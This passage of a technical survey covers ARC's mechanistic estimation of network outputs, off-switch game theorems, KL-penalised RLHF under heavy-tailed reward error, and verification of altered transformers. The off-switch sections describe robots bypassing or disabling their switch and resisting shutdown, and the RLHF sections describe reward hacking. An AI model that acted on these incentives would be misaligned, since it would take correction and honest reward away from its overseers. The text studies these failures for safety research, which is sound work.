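Wu and colleagues fix the weights and average over inputs, whereas much infinite-width theory fixes an input and averages over random weights. Their approach is closer to what a safety test needs, because people want to know about the particular network they have.

The obvious method is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. Getting an error of about ε takes 1/ε² samples, and each sample takes about n² operations, for a total of order n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, instead tracks a summary of the distribution of activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs.

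The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from Gaussian. The algorithm chooses a maximum order K and proceeds as follows:

- It starts from the input distribution, where all means are 0, all variances are 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
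- At each weight matrix, it transforms the cumulants exactly, since a linear map acts on cumulants in a simple way.
- At each activation function, it expands the function in Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian variables, and computes the new cumulants approximately from a truncated formula.
- At the output, it returns the means.

Each neuron's input in the first hidden layer is exactly Gaussian with mean 0. If its standard deviation is σ, the mean after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. From the second layer on, the neurons' inputs are only approximately Gaussian, and the higher cumulants correct for the difference.

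The covariance of two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible and the truncation can drop them. But a neuron's covariance with itself is of order 1, and its powers don't shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues compute the terms with repeated neurons separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider. With both corrections, the squared error falls as 1/n^K.

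They prove that the basic algorithm needs as much compute as sampling, n²/ε², and that a version with a more compact representation of the cumulants needs only n/ε², provided ε² is at most of order 1/n². At large widths, the compact version therefore uses about n times less compute than sampling.

### What the theorem bounds and what the tests add

The theorem bounds the squared error averaged over random weights. It holds in the limit of large width, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they can extend the proof to general activation functions. Unlike the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, the algorithm returns an estimate without bounding its error on the particular network being analyzed.

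The average error over random weights only weakly constrains the error at unusual weights. If the mean squared error is ε², at most one random network in 100 can have a squared error above 100ε². But every network that training produces could be in that 1%, because training selects weights for their effect on the loss.

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks of width 256 and took the average over 2³⁴ samples as the true answer. Their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four, but did worse than sampling with eight layers at K = 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did little to optimize the code.

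The rare-event tests are the most relevant to safety. In a network with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. With compute equivalent to 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. With the same compute, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 2 in a million. This is an advantage over testing, but only for random networks, which have not been trained to make the rare event more or less likely.

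### The White-Box Estimation Challenge and the effect of depth

Depth is a problem even when the weights are random. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most of order (L/n)^K for a network with L layers of width n. Going from 4 to 32 layers at the same width would then multiply this bound by 8³ = 512 when K is 3.

ARC set up a public contest on the problem (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entrants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average outputs within a fixed computing budget, by any method. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, told entrants at the outset that ARC's methods "break down as the depth grows". In Phase 1 the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box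 Estimation Challenge is live*.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method falls from 46 times at depth 4 to 1.3 times at depth 32, where the method also becomes unstable. A fourth-order version ran out of memory even with 122 GB. One entrant traced the problem to errors in the estimated means. With these initial weights, such errors neither grow nor die out as they pass through a layer, so errors from all 32 layers accumulate.

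Better engineering would probably not have been enough. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry describes a team that replaced every approximation in a standard analytic method with the true value, which is possible only when the answer is already known. Even that version would have placed only about fifth. In jamesrahenry's comparison across network sizes, sampling overtook analytic methods at about 24 layers for width 64, but only beyond 48 layers for width 1,024. At the contest's width of 256 and depth of 32, the two were almost equal.

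The organizers set the Phase 2 networks at 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The Phase 1 results already show that the theorem's fixed-depth assumption matters in practice, since a network can be wide by ordinary standards and still too deep for the method to beat sampling.

### What training adds

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* states that its algorithm relies on random weights. The algorithm starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order deviations from it, but the paper notes that specific higher-order deviations can matter much more in a trained network.

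For example, suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1. The first two are independent and the third is their product. All three means and all the pairwise covariances are 0, so a second-order summary cannot distinguish them from three independent neurons. Now let the next neuron compute ReLU(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 2). Its output is 1 when all three are +1, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 0.25. A Gaussian with the same means and variances gives about 0.11. Such a strong three-way dependence is unlikely to arise by chance in a wide random network, but training can create one whenever doing so reduces the loss.

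Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem when they used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the estimates have good guarantees only for random networks and the smaller network became less random as it trained.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) main theoretical work on trained networks concerns an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer keeps its random weights, and gradient descent trains only the second. According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even in this setting, because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial in its inputs and gives the estimator the coefficients as extra information. The estimator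 must then sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. ARC can compute this sum by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but had made only partial progress on the case where it is merely large. The hidden features are also fixed by design, as in lazy training, so even a complete solution would not cover feature learning.

Small trained networks show how much that leaves out. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny models trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The models for this task are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. ARC's aim is to derive each model's accuracy from its weights:

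| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully understood, with an estimate far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood, with an estimate that roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood, with no estimate that matches sampling |

For the smallest model, ARC could check each region in which the network is linear. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the largest of the three models has too many to check.

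In the 432-parameter model, ARC found some clear learned features. One neuron holds approximately the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if all were negative), and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that value. Three more neurons compute similar maxima, two of them leaving out one position. Their weights are close to +1, −1 or 0, a pattern that independent random weights would almost never produce. This is direct evidence of feature learning in a finite network, which a fixed random kernel does not capture.

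Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not account for them. It also had no way to control the approximation errors in the part it did understand. ARC has posed an open challenge to find an estimate for this model that matches sampling, and would regard one as a major research breakthrough. The model is also only 16 neurons wide, much narrower than the networks the theorem covers.

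### The base case of an induction

ARC defends its work on random networks as the "base case" of something like a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so a method that handles random weights covers the start of training. The inductive step would update the estimator after each gradient step, giving it "advice" about the structure that the gradient step added. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the goal, which is for developers to monitor training, turn new structure into advice, use that advice to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and train the model to reduce that estimate. This would also require handling realistic inputs, such as messages to a chatbot, instead of Gaussian noise.

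The belief behind this plan is the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, every architecture has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation can be no longer than a constant times the number of parameters. In the version for trained networks, another algorithm builds the explanation from the training process in about the time that training takes. The estimator's error is averaged over randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

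The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, an estimator might run the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and get an output of 1 every time. If it has found no reason for this and its default estimate of the average is 0, it should estimate the average output as 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampling method would estimate 1.

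Even a proof of this principle would not directly guarantee good estimates of rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million. Sampling with 10,000 inputs has a typical error of √(10⁻⁶/10⁴) = 10⁻⁵, ten times the probability, and an estimator that only matches sampling may be equally far off. ARC expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling in every case to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have structure to exploit, but the principle does not imply this.

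In ARC's illustration, a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and a few million samples are enough to estimate it. This estimate relies on the events being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. An explanation of a trained network therefore has to capture the dependencies that training created, or the estimate can be far too low.

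ARC has found estimators that match sampling for several other problems, but the problems that *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes have only random parameters, not learned ones. More recently, ARC tried to prove a conjecture stronger than the matching sampling principle. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N with N samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which the corresponding sum is finite, which would make it slightly but strictly better than sampling. This would have given AI systems a precise target to search for without a definition of "mechanistic".

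Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. It disproves one form of the conjecture and makes the main form very likely false. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, and they lowered their confidence in that principle only a little. But they became more pessimistic about finding a simple formal substitute for it, and they have largely stopped this line of work.

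In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, separates two bets behind the whole programme. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, which include explaining models trained on real-world data, before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

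## Theorems about deference and reward that assume ideal humans or mild errors

Some alignment theorems rest on simplifying assumptions about the person who supervises an AI system or the errors in its reward, rather than about the network. One prominent example concerns a robot's incentive to let people switch it off, and another concerns a penalty meant to limit the damage from a flawed reward.

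### The off-switch game

An AI system with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed building robots that maximize a person's utility while remaining uncertain what that utility is. In their game, the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, and it has three options:

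- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The person then allows the action (payoff U) or switches the robot off (payoff 0).

The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. A perfectly rational person blocks the action exactly when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without deferring, the robot can expect at most max(E[U], 0). Deferring is worth at least this much, and strictly more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

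Suppose U is +4 with probability 0.75 and −4 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability p. Deferring is then worth 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p, which falls below 2, the value of acting, once p exceeds 0.25. More generally, if G = E[max(U, 0)] is the expected benefit of the action and H = E[max(−U, 0)] is the expected harm, deferring beats acting only if p is less than H/(G + H). The less harm the robot expects relative to benefit, the fewer errors it tolerates, and any error rate above zero will stop it deferring if the expected harm is small enough. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which U is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90. G is then 40.5 and H is 0.5, so the robot stops deferring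 at an error rate of about 1.2%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyzed human error, using a model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The person allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means less reliable choices. With β = 1, the person chooses wrongly 38% of the time when U is 0.5 or −0.5, but only 1.8% of the time when it is 4 or −4. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is:

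Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's choices track U. The second is large when the robot has a strong opinion and the person often overrules it. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Designers can't get deference just by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot isn't very useful.

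### Deference by the robot's own calculation

The theorem bounds how much the robot expects to gain by deferring, given its own beliefs. But people want a robot that actually lets them switch it off, especially when those beliefs are wrong.

In the example with +4 and −4, suppose the designers mistakenly give −4 a prior probability of zero. The robot then values acting at 4 and deferring at 4(1 − p), so it acts on its own whenever p is above zero. The true values of acting and deferring are still 2 and 3 − 4p.

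Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a similar failure caused by an error in the robot's reward function. A risky action has a reward of 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. A safe action has a reward of 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign and the robot calculates the risky action's reward as 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54, which is more than the safe action or shutting down, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the true reward is −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average reward, and because no outcome has a reward above 2, the average is negative.

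An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which makes the game worth 0.9. The loss returns if the robot can avoid the situations where the switch works. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problems if the example were changed trivially.

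Defenders of the approach can answer that a robot is sometimes right not to defer. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and colleagues argue that blind obedience is the wrong long-term aim, since a robot with a perfect model of the person can always do better. They also found that a robot whose model leaves out features the person cares about obeys too little, while one whose model has extra, irrelevant features obeys more. They therefore recommend richer models and checks that detect when a robot's model is missing something.

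Carey objects that such checks depend on other parts of the model. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It will predict the person's choices perfectly, pass the check, and then carry out the bad action every time.

Neth accepts that ignoring an unreliable person can be rational, but only for a robot with a reasonable prior. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

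Neth also questions the analogy between deferring and gathering information. Free information can't make an ideal expected-utility maximizer worse off on average, because it can still choose any action afterwards. A robot that defers gives up that choice. In Neth's example with an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, while listening and then deciding is worth 40, because the robot would go ahead whatever the person said. Even the guarantee about free information requires the robot to maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to such decision rules.

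The theorem therefore shows which conditions deference depends on, but not how often real people and AI systems meet them.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

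| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person has to decide from the version alone. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so the person blocks it, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it. Always deferring therefore yields an average of 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately and deferring only on modern code, which yields an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best joint policy therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the person is rational and both players have the same goal.

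Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is still optimal if the person's observations already contain everything relevant in the assistant's, or if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. In the example, one message about the code type is enough, and the average payoff rises to 2. But giving the person only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less often. This happens in a variant with three versions of the operating system when the person sees the full version number instead of only its first digit, even though the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

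Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the switch may be harmful even though it raises the shared payoff in these games, because a payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. If it doesn't, the person might still want to stop a policy that is optimal in the game.

### Learning the answer and then ignoring the switch

Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged, is that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If there are other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn U, and then decide. In the example with +4 and −4, this plan is worth 3 if the robot can learn U perfectly without losing any utility. Deferring is worth 3 − 4p, so any chance of human error makes disabling the switch the better choice.

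This is closely related to what critics call the problem of fully updated deference. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky in an exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Yudkowsky argued that a robot could resist shutdown, extract all the evidence it can about human preferences, and then act on what it concludes. If its way of learning from people is flawed, acting on that conclusion may be disastrous, and the robot no longer has a reason to defer to people.

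Russell replied that the robot becomes certain of a wrong answer only if its prior excluded the right one, and a sufficiently broad prior would include it. Until the robot is certain what the person will decide, it has a reason to ask. Russell added that a small error in the prior may be tolerable. If the robot maximizes a utility function that differs from the true one by 0.1%, people might still get 99.9% of the possible benefit.

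Yudkowsky answered that the robot stops asking when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows more concretely that observing a person's action can leave the robot unsure between the true goal and a rival one if the action is optimal under both, however rational the person is. The disagreement is then about whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. The off-switch theorem can't settle this, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are right and that the person is its only source of evidence.

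### A penalty for moving away from the base model

The second kind of theorem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A reward model can fit the comparisons well and still be a poor training target, because training pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model overrates.

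Developers often limit this by penalizing divergence from the base model, the language model as it was before this training. If π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives response y and π(y) is the new model's probability, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The KL divergence between two models is zero if they are identical. Raising the probability of one response from 0.001 to 0.1, and scaling down all the others by the same factor, gives a KL divergence of about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Training maximizes the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

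The measured reward is R = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the reward model's error. The penalty limits KL divergence, but developers want a high V. To connect the two, they need a bound on the average of X under the new model, which plays the role of g in the transfer inequality. For some errors, the KL divergence gives such a bound. For example, if X is normally distributed over the base model's responses with mean 0 and standard deviation s, its average under the new model is at most s√(2·KL), so any average measured reward above that amount must come from V.

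For example, suppose V and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies each response's base probability by e^(R/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. This raises the average of R to 4 at a KL divergence of 4 nats. The average error is at most √8, or about 2.8, so the average true value must be at least 1.2, and in this case it is 2.

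The result is so good because V and X are independent. Since e^(R/λ) is the product of e^(V/λ) and e^(X/λ), the distribution of V shifts exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. The error accounts for half of the KL divergence but doesn't reduce the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the average true value arbitrarily high.

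### Heavy-tailed errors

The result reverses if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in x. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the true value is light-tailed, the policy's average true value approaches the base model's as the KL limit shrinks, so the policy can earn a very high reward while being about as useful as the base model.

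The proof uses a policy that gives a tiny extra probability to responses with enormous rewards. Suppose a reward above t has probability 1/t³ under the base model, and the new policy raises this probability to 10/t. At t = 10,000, the new policy produces such responses 0.1% of the time, which raises the average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises by the same amount, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the tail probability were e^(−t) instead, raising the average reward by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least about 12 nats.

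Strictly speaking, this theorem does not apply to a language model with a maximum response length. Such a model has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore ask whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the rewards well over the range they cover, and whether that range is large enough to matter.

The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to find a policy with almost no divergence. They worry more about training that fixes the KL divergence, where making rare errors more extreme may be the most efficient way to raise the reward.

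*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large increases in probability. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 13.8 at t = 10,000 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty grows as the policy's errors become more extreme. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence caps the measured reward R for a broad class of heavy tails, but this doesn't guarantee that V improves. In their experiments, which used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model, the Rényi penalty kept measured and true reward closer together than KL did.

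### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal for the Pythia model on random text and for Starling on Llama's responses. The shape of Starling's distribution on random text was ambiguous.

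Sampling reveals little about very rare responses, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. This falls far short of what the heavy-tail theorem needs, which is enormous rewards for little divergence, though they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

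Later evidence also favours light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on a small language model's attempts at competition mathematics. In all nine additional cases, a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well, although the rest of the distribution was far from normal. However, the one-in-a-million responses that could matter under strong optimization are much further into the tail than the top 20% as a whole.

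These studies measure the reward R, whereas the theorems are about the error X. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed reward strong evidence of light-tailed error, but they doubt that the error is independent of the true value. In one of their examples, the error depends on the true value V, which is normal with standard deviation 1. For mediocre responses, those with V between −1 and 1, the error is normal with standard deviation 2, and for all others it is zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. But as the penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on the mediocre responses, because only they can have large positive errors, and the average true value stops growing.

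Dependence of this kind could explain why reward models with light tails still fail. Kwa and colleagues offer it as the likely reason for a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that true performance eventually falls as training raises the measured reward. Experiments have given mixed results on whether the KL penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training Llama-3.1-8B against a language model that scored its responses, with no KL penalty and with four penalty weights. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking (high scores without real quality) in all five cases. By contrast, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model, but that training worked better without the penalty when the reward model had been fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar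 responses.

Some developers no longer use the KL penalty. The training method *DAPO* (2025) drops it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. It also replaces the reward model with an automatic check that gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. These rewards are bounded, which rules out the heavy-tail failure, but without the penalty, the theorems about it no longer apply.

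Many tasks, such as clinical counselling and creative writing, have no answer that a program can check. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for these two tasks using only a preference reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Training lasted longer and gave better results when a second language model periodically looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage and wrote new penalties for them.

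## Certificates for transformers altered so that they can be verified

A certificate bounds the behaviour of one trained network using its actual weights, so it needs no assumptions about infinite width, typical weights or ideal supervisors. But standard transformers are hard to certify, so researchers often change the architecture before training to make verification easier. The certificate then holds only for the altered network.

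### Bound propagation

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers and tested it on small classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. The verifier lets the vector for one word move within a distance r of its original position and tries to prove that the correct label still gets the higher score. Computing the correct label's smallest possible lead exactly is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network, so the verifier computes a lower bound on it. If this bound is positive, no allowed change can flip the prediction. A search over r then gives the certified radius, the largest distance at which the proof succeeds.

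The method is called bound propagation. For every neuron, the verifier finds two linear functions of the word vector x that enclose the neuron's value z:

a·x + b ≤ z(x) ≤ a′·x + b′

It derives these bounds layer by layer:

- A matrix multiplication is already linear, so linear bounds on its inputs combine into linear bounds on its outputs.
- A ReLU whose input can have either sign lies below the straight line between its endpoints. It also lies above both 0 and its own input, and the verifier picks whichever of these two lower bounds leaves the smaller gap.
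- Attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, so both factors can change with the input. Suppose s lies between s₁ and s₂, and t between t₁ and t₂. Then (s − s₁)(t − t₁) cannot be negative, which gives st ≥ t₁s + s₁t − s₁t₁. Similarly, (s − s₁)(t₂ − t) ≥ 0 gives st ≤ t₂s + s₁t − s₁t₂.
- The verifier splits the softmax into exponentials, their sum, the reciprocal of the sum, and a product. The exponential and the reciprocal are convex, so each lies below the line between its endpoints and above any of its tangents. For the exponential, the tangent has to stay positive over the whole range, because the sum ends up in a denominator.

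For example, if two factors s and t both lie between 0 and 1, their product lies between the bounds 0 and s. When s = t = 0.5, the bounds are 0 and 0.5, and the true product is 0.25, halfway between them.

At the output, the verifier has a linear lower bound a·x + b on the correct label's lead. The bound's smallest value within distance r of the original vector x₀ is a·x₀ + b − r‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of a.

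Each step's bounds contain every output the real component can produce, so the whole computation is a relaxation. A successful verification therefore proves the property for the network that the verifier analyzed, but a failed attempt leaves open whether the property holds.

The enclosures become looser with depth. Shi and colleagues compared each certified radius with the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that flips the prediction when it replaces the original. No correct radius can exceed that distance. On Yelp reviews, the average certified radius was 48% of that distance for one-layer networks and 7% for three-layer networks. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), it fell from 69% to 29%. The averages cover only ten test sentences per model.

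Interval arithmetic, a simpler method that tracks only a lowest and a highest number for each neuron, certified a much smaller average radius for the three-layer Yelp network, about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ compared with 0.072 for linear bounds. An example in the documentation of LeanCert, a library of verified interval arithmetic, shows why. If x and the mean both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic puts their difference between −0.2 and 0.2, even when x always equals the mean. Linear bounds track how both terms depend on the input, so what they share can cancel.

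### Layer normalization without the division

The networks in these experiments were not standard transformers. Shi and colleagues replaced layer normalization with a version that omits the division by the standard deviation,

f(x) = γ(x − μ) + β,

and trained networks with this version from scratch. The altered step is linear, so the verifier handles it without any loss. But it is a substitution, since it no longer removes differences in scale between vectors.

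Shi and colleagues reported the change openly and measured its effect. They ran the same verifier on networks with standard normalization, with the altered version and with none. The table gives averages, with distances in Euclidean length:

| Network | Normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Distance to nearest word that flips the prediction | Radius as share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
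| Yelp, 1 layer | Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| | No division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| | None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | Standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.016% |
| | No division | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 | 14% |
| | None | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.0 | 15% |
| SST, 1 layer | Standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 | 0.08% |
| | No division | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.7 | 69% |
| | None | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.6 | 71% |
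| SST, 2 layers | Standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.6 | 0.017% |
| | No division | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.6 | 50% |
| | None | 83.5% | 0.306 | 0.6 | 50% |

Accuracy hardly changes. Removing normalization altogether gives almost the same results as removing only the division, so the division accounts for nearly all of the difference in certified radius.

That difference is hard to interpret from the radii alone. In the standard networks, the nearest word that flips the prediction is 14 to 25 times as far away. One likely reason is that these networks normalize the word vectors right after the embedding layer, so the vectors' overall length has little effect on the output and training can leave them much longer. The gap is even wider in the last column, which corrects for such differences in scale.

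Even the last column doesn't show how robust the standard networks are. For the one-layer Yelp network, the true radius could be anywhere from 0.019 to 15.4. The bounds may be very loose, or the network may fail at nearby vectors that don't correspond to words. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to loose bounds, which is plausible given how the verifier handles the division.

To bound 1/σ from above, the verifier needs a lower bound on σ, which it computes from separate lower bounds on the squares (xᵢ − μ)². If xᵢ − μ can be either positive or negative, the lower bound on its square is 0. Suppose the centred vector is (t, 1 − t, −t, t − 1), with t between −0.1 and 1.1. Each entry is zero for some t, so all four lower bounds are 0. The verifier therefore has to allow a variance of zero, where 1/σ is finite only because of the small constant ε and reaches 316 for ε = 0.00001. But the four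 entries are never zero together. The true variance is (t² + (1 − t)²)/2, which is at least 0.25, so the true 1/σ never exceeds 2. In the next attention layer, the verifier multiplies the inflated range by other wide ranges.

### Deploying the altered network

Someone who wants a certified classifier can deploy the altered one. The certificate then applies to the network in use, with no transfer gap. Shi and colleagues recommend the modification for this reason and because it reduces accuracy only slightly.

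Larger models also seem able to do without standard normalization. *Stronger Normalization Free Transformers* (2026) reports that well-designed functions applied to each number separately can outperform normalization layers. Such functions should suit bound propagation better than a division whose denominator depends on the whole vector. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports removing layer normalization from all GPT-2 models by fine-tuning. Even without normalization layers, these models are not easy to certify, because attention also loosens the bounds at every layer.

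The altered network may also be less robust than the standard one. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* finds that an attention layer's sensitivity to small changes in its input is directly related to the input's norm, and gives this as a theoretical explanation for why transformers need layer normalization. A developer who drops the division from layer normalization to obtain a certificate might therefore replace a robust network that nobody can certify with a more fragile one that has a small certified radius. Shi and colleagues' comparison cannot rule this out, because the true radii of the standard networks are unknown.

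Deploying the altered network also requires being able to choose the architecture and afford retraining. An outside auditor has to assess the model that a company already runs. Certifying a retrained variant wouldn't help the auditor without a bound on the transfer gap between the two networks, whose weights differ throughout.

### Later verifiers

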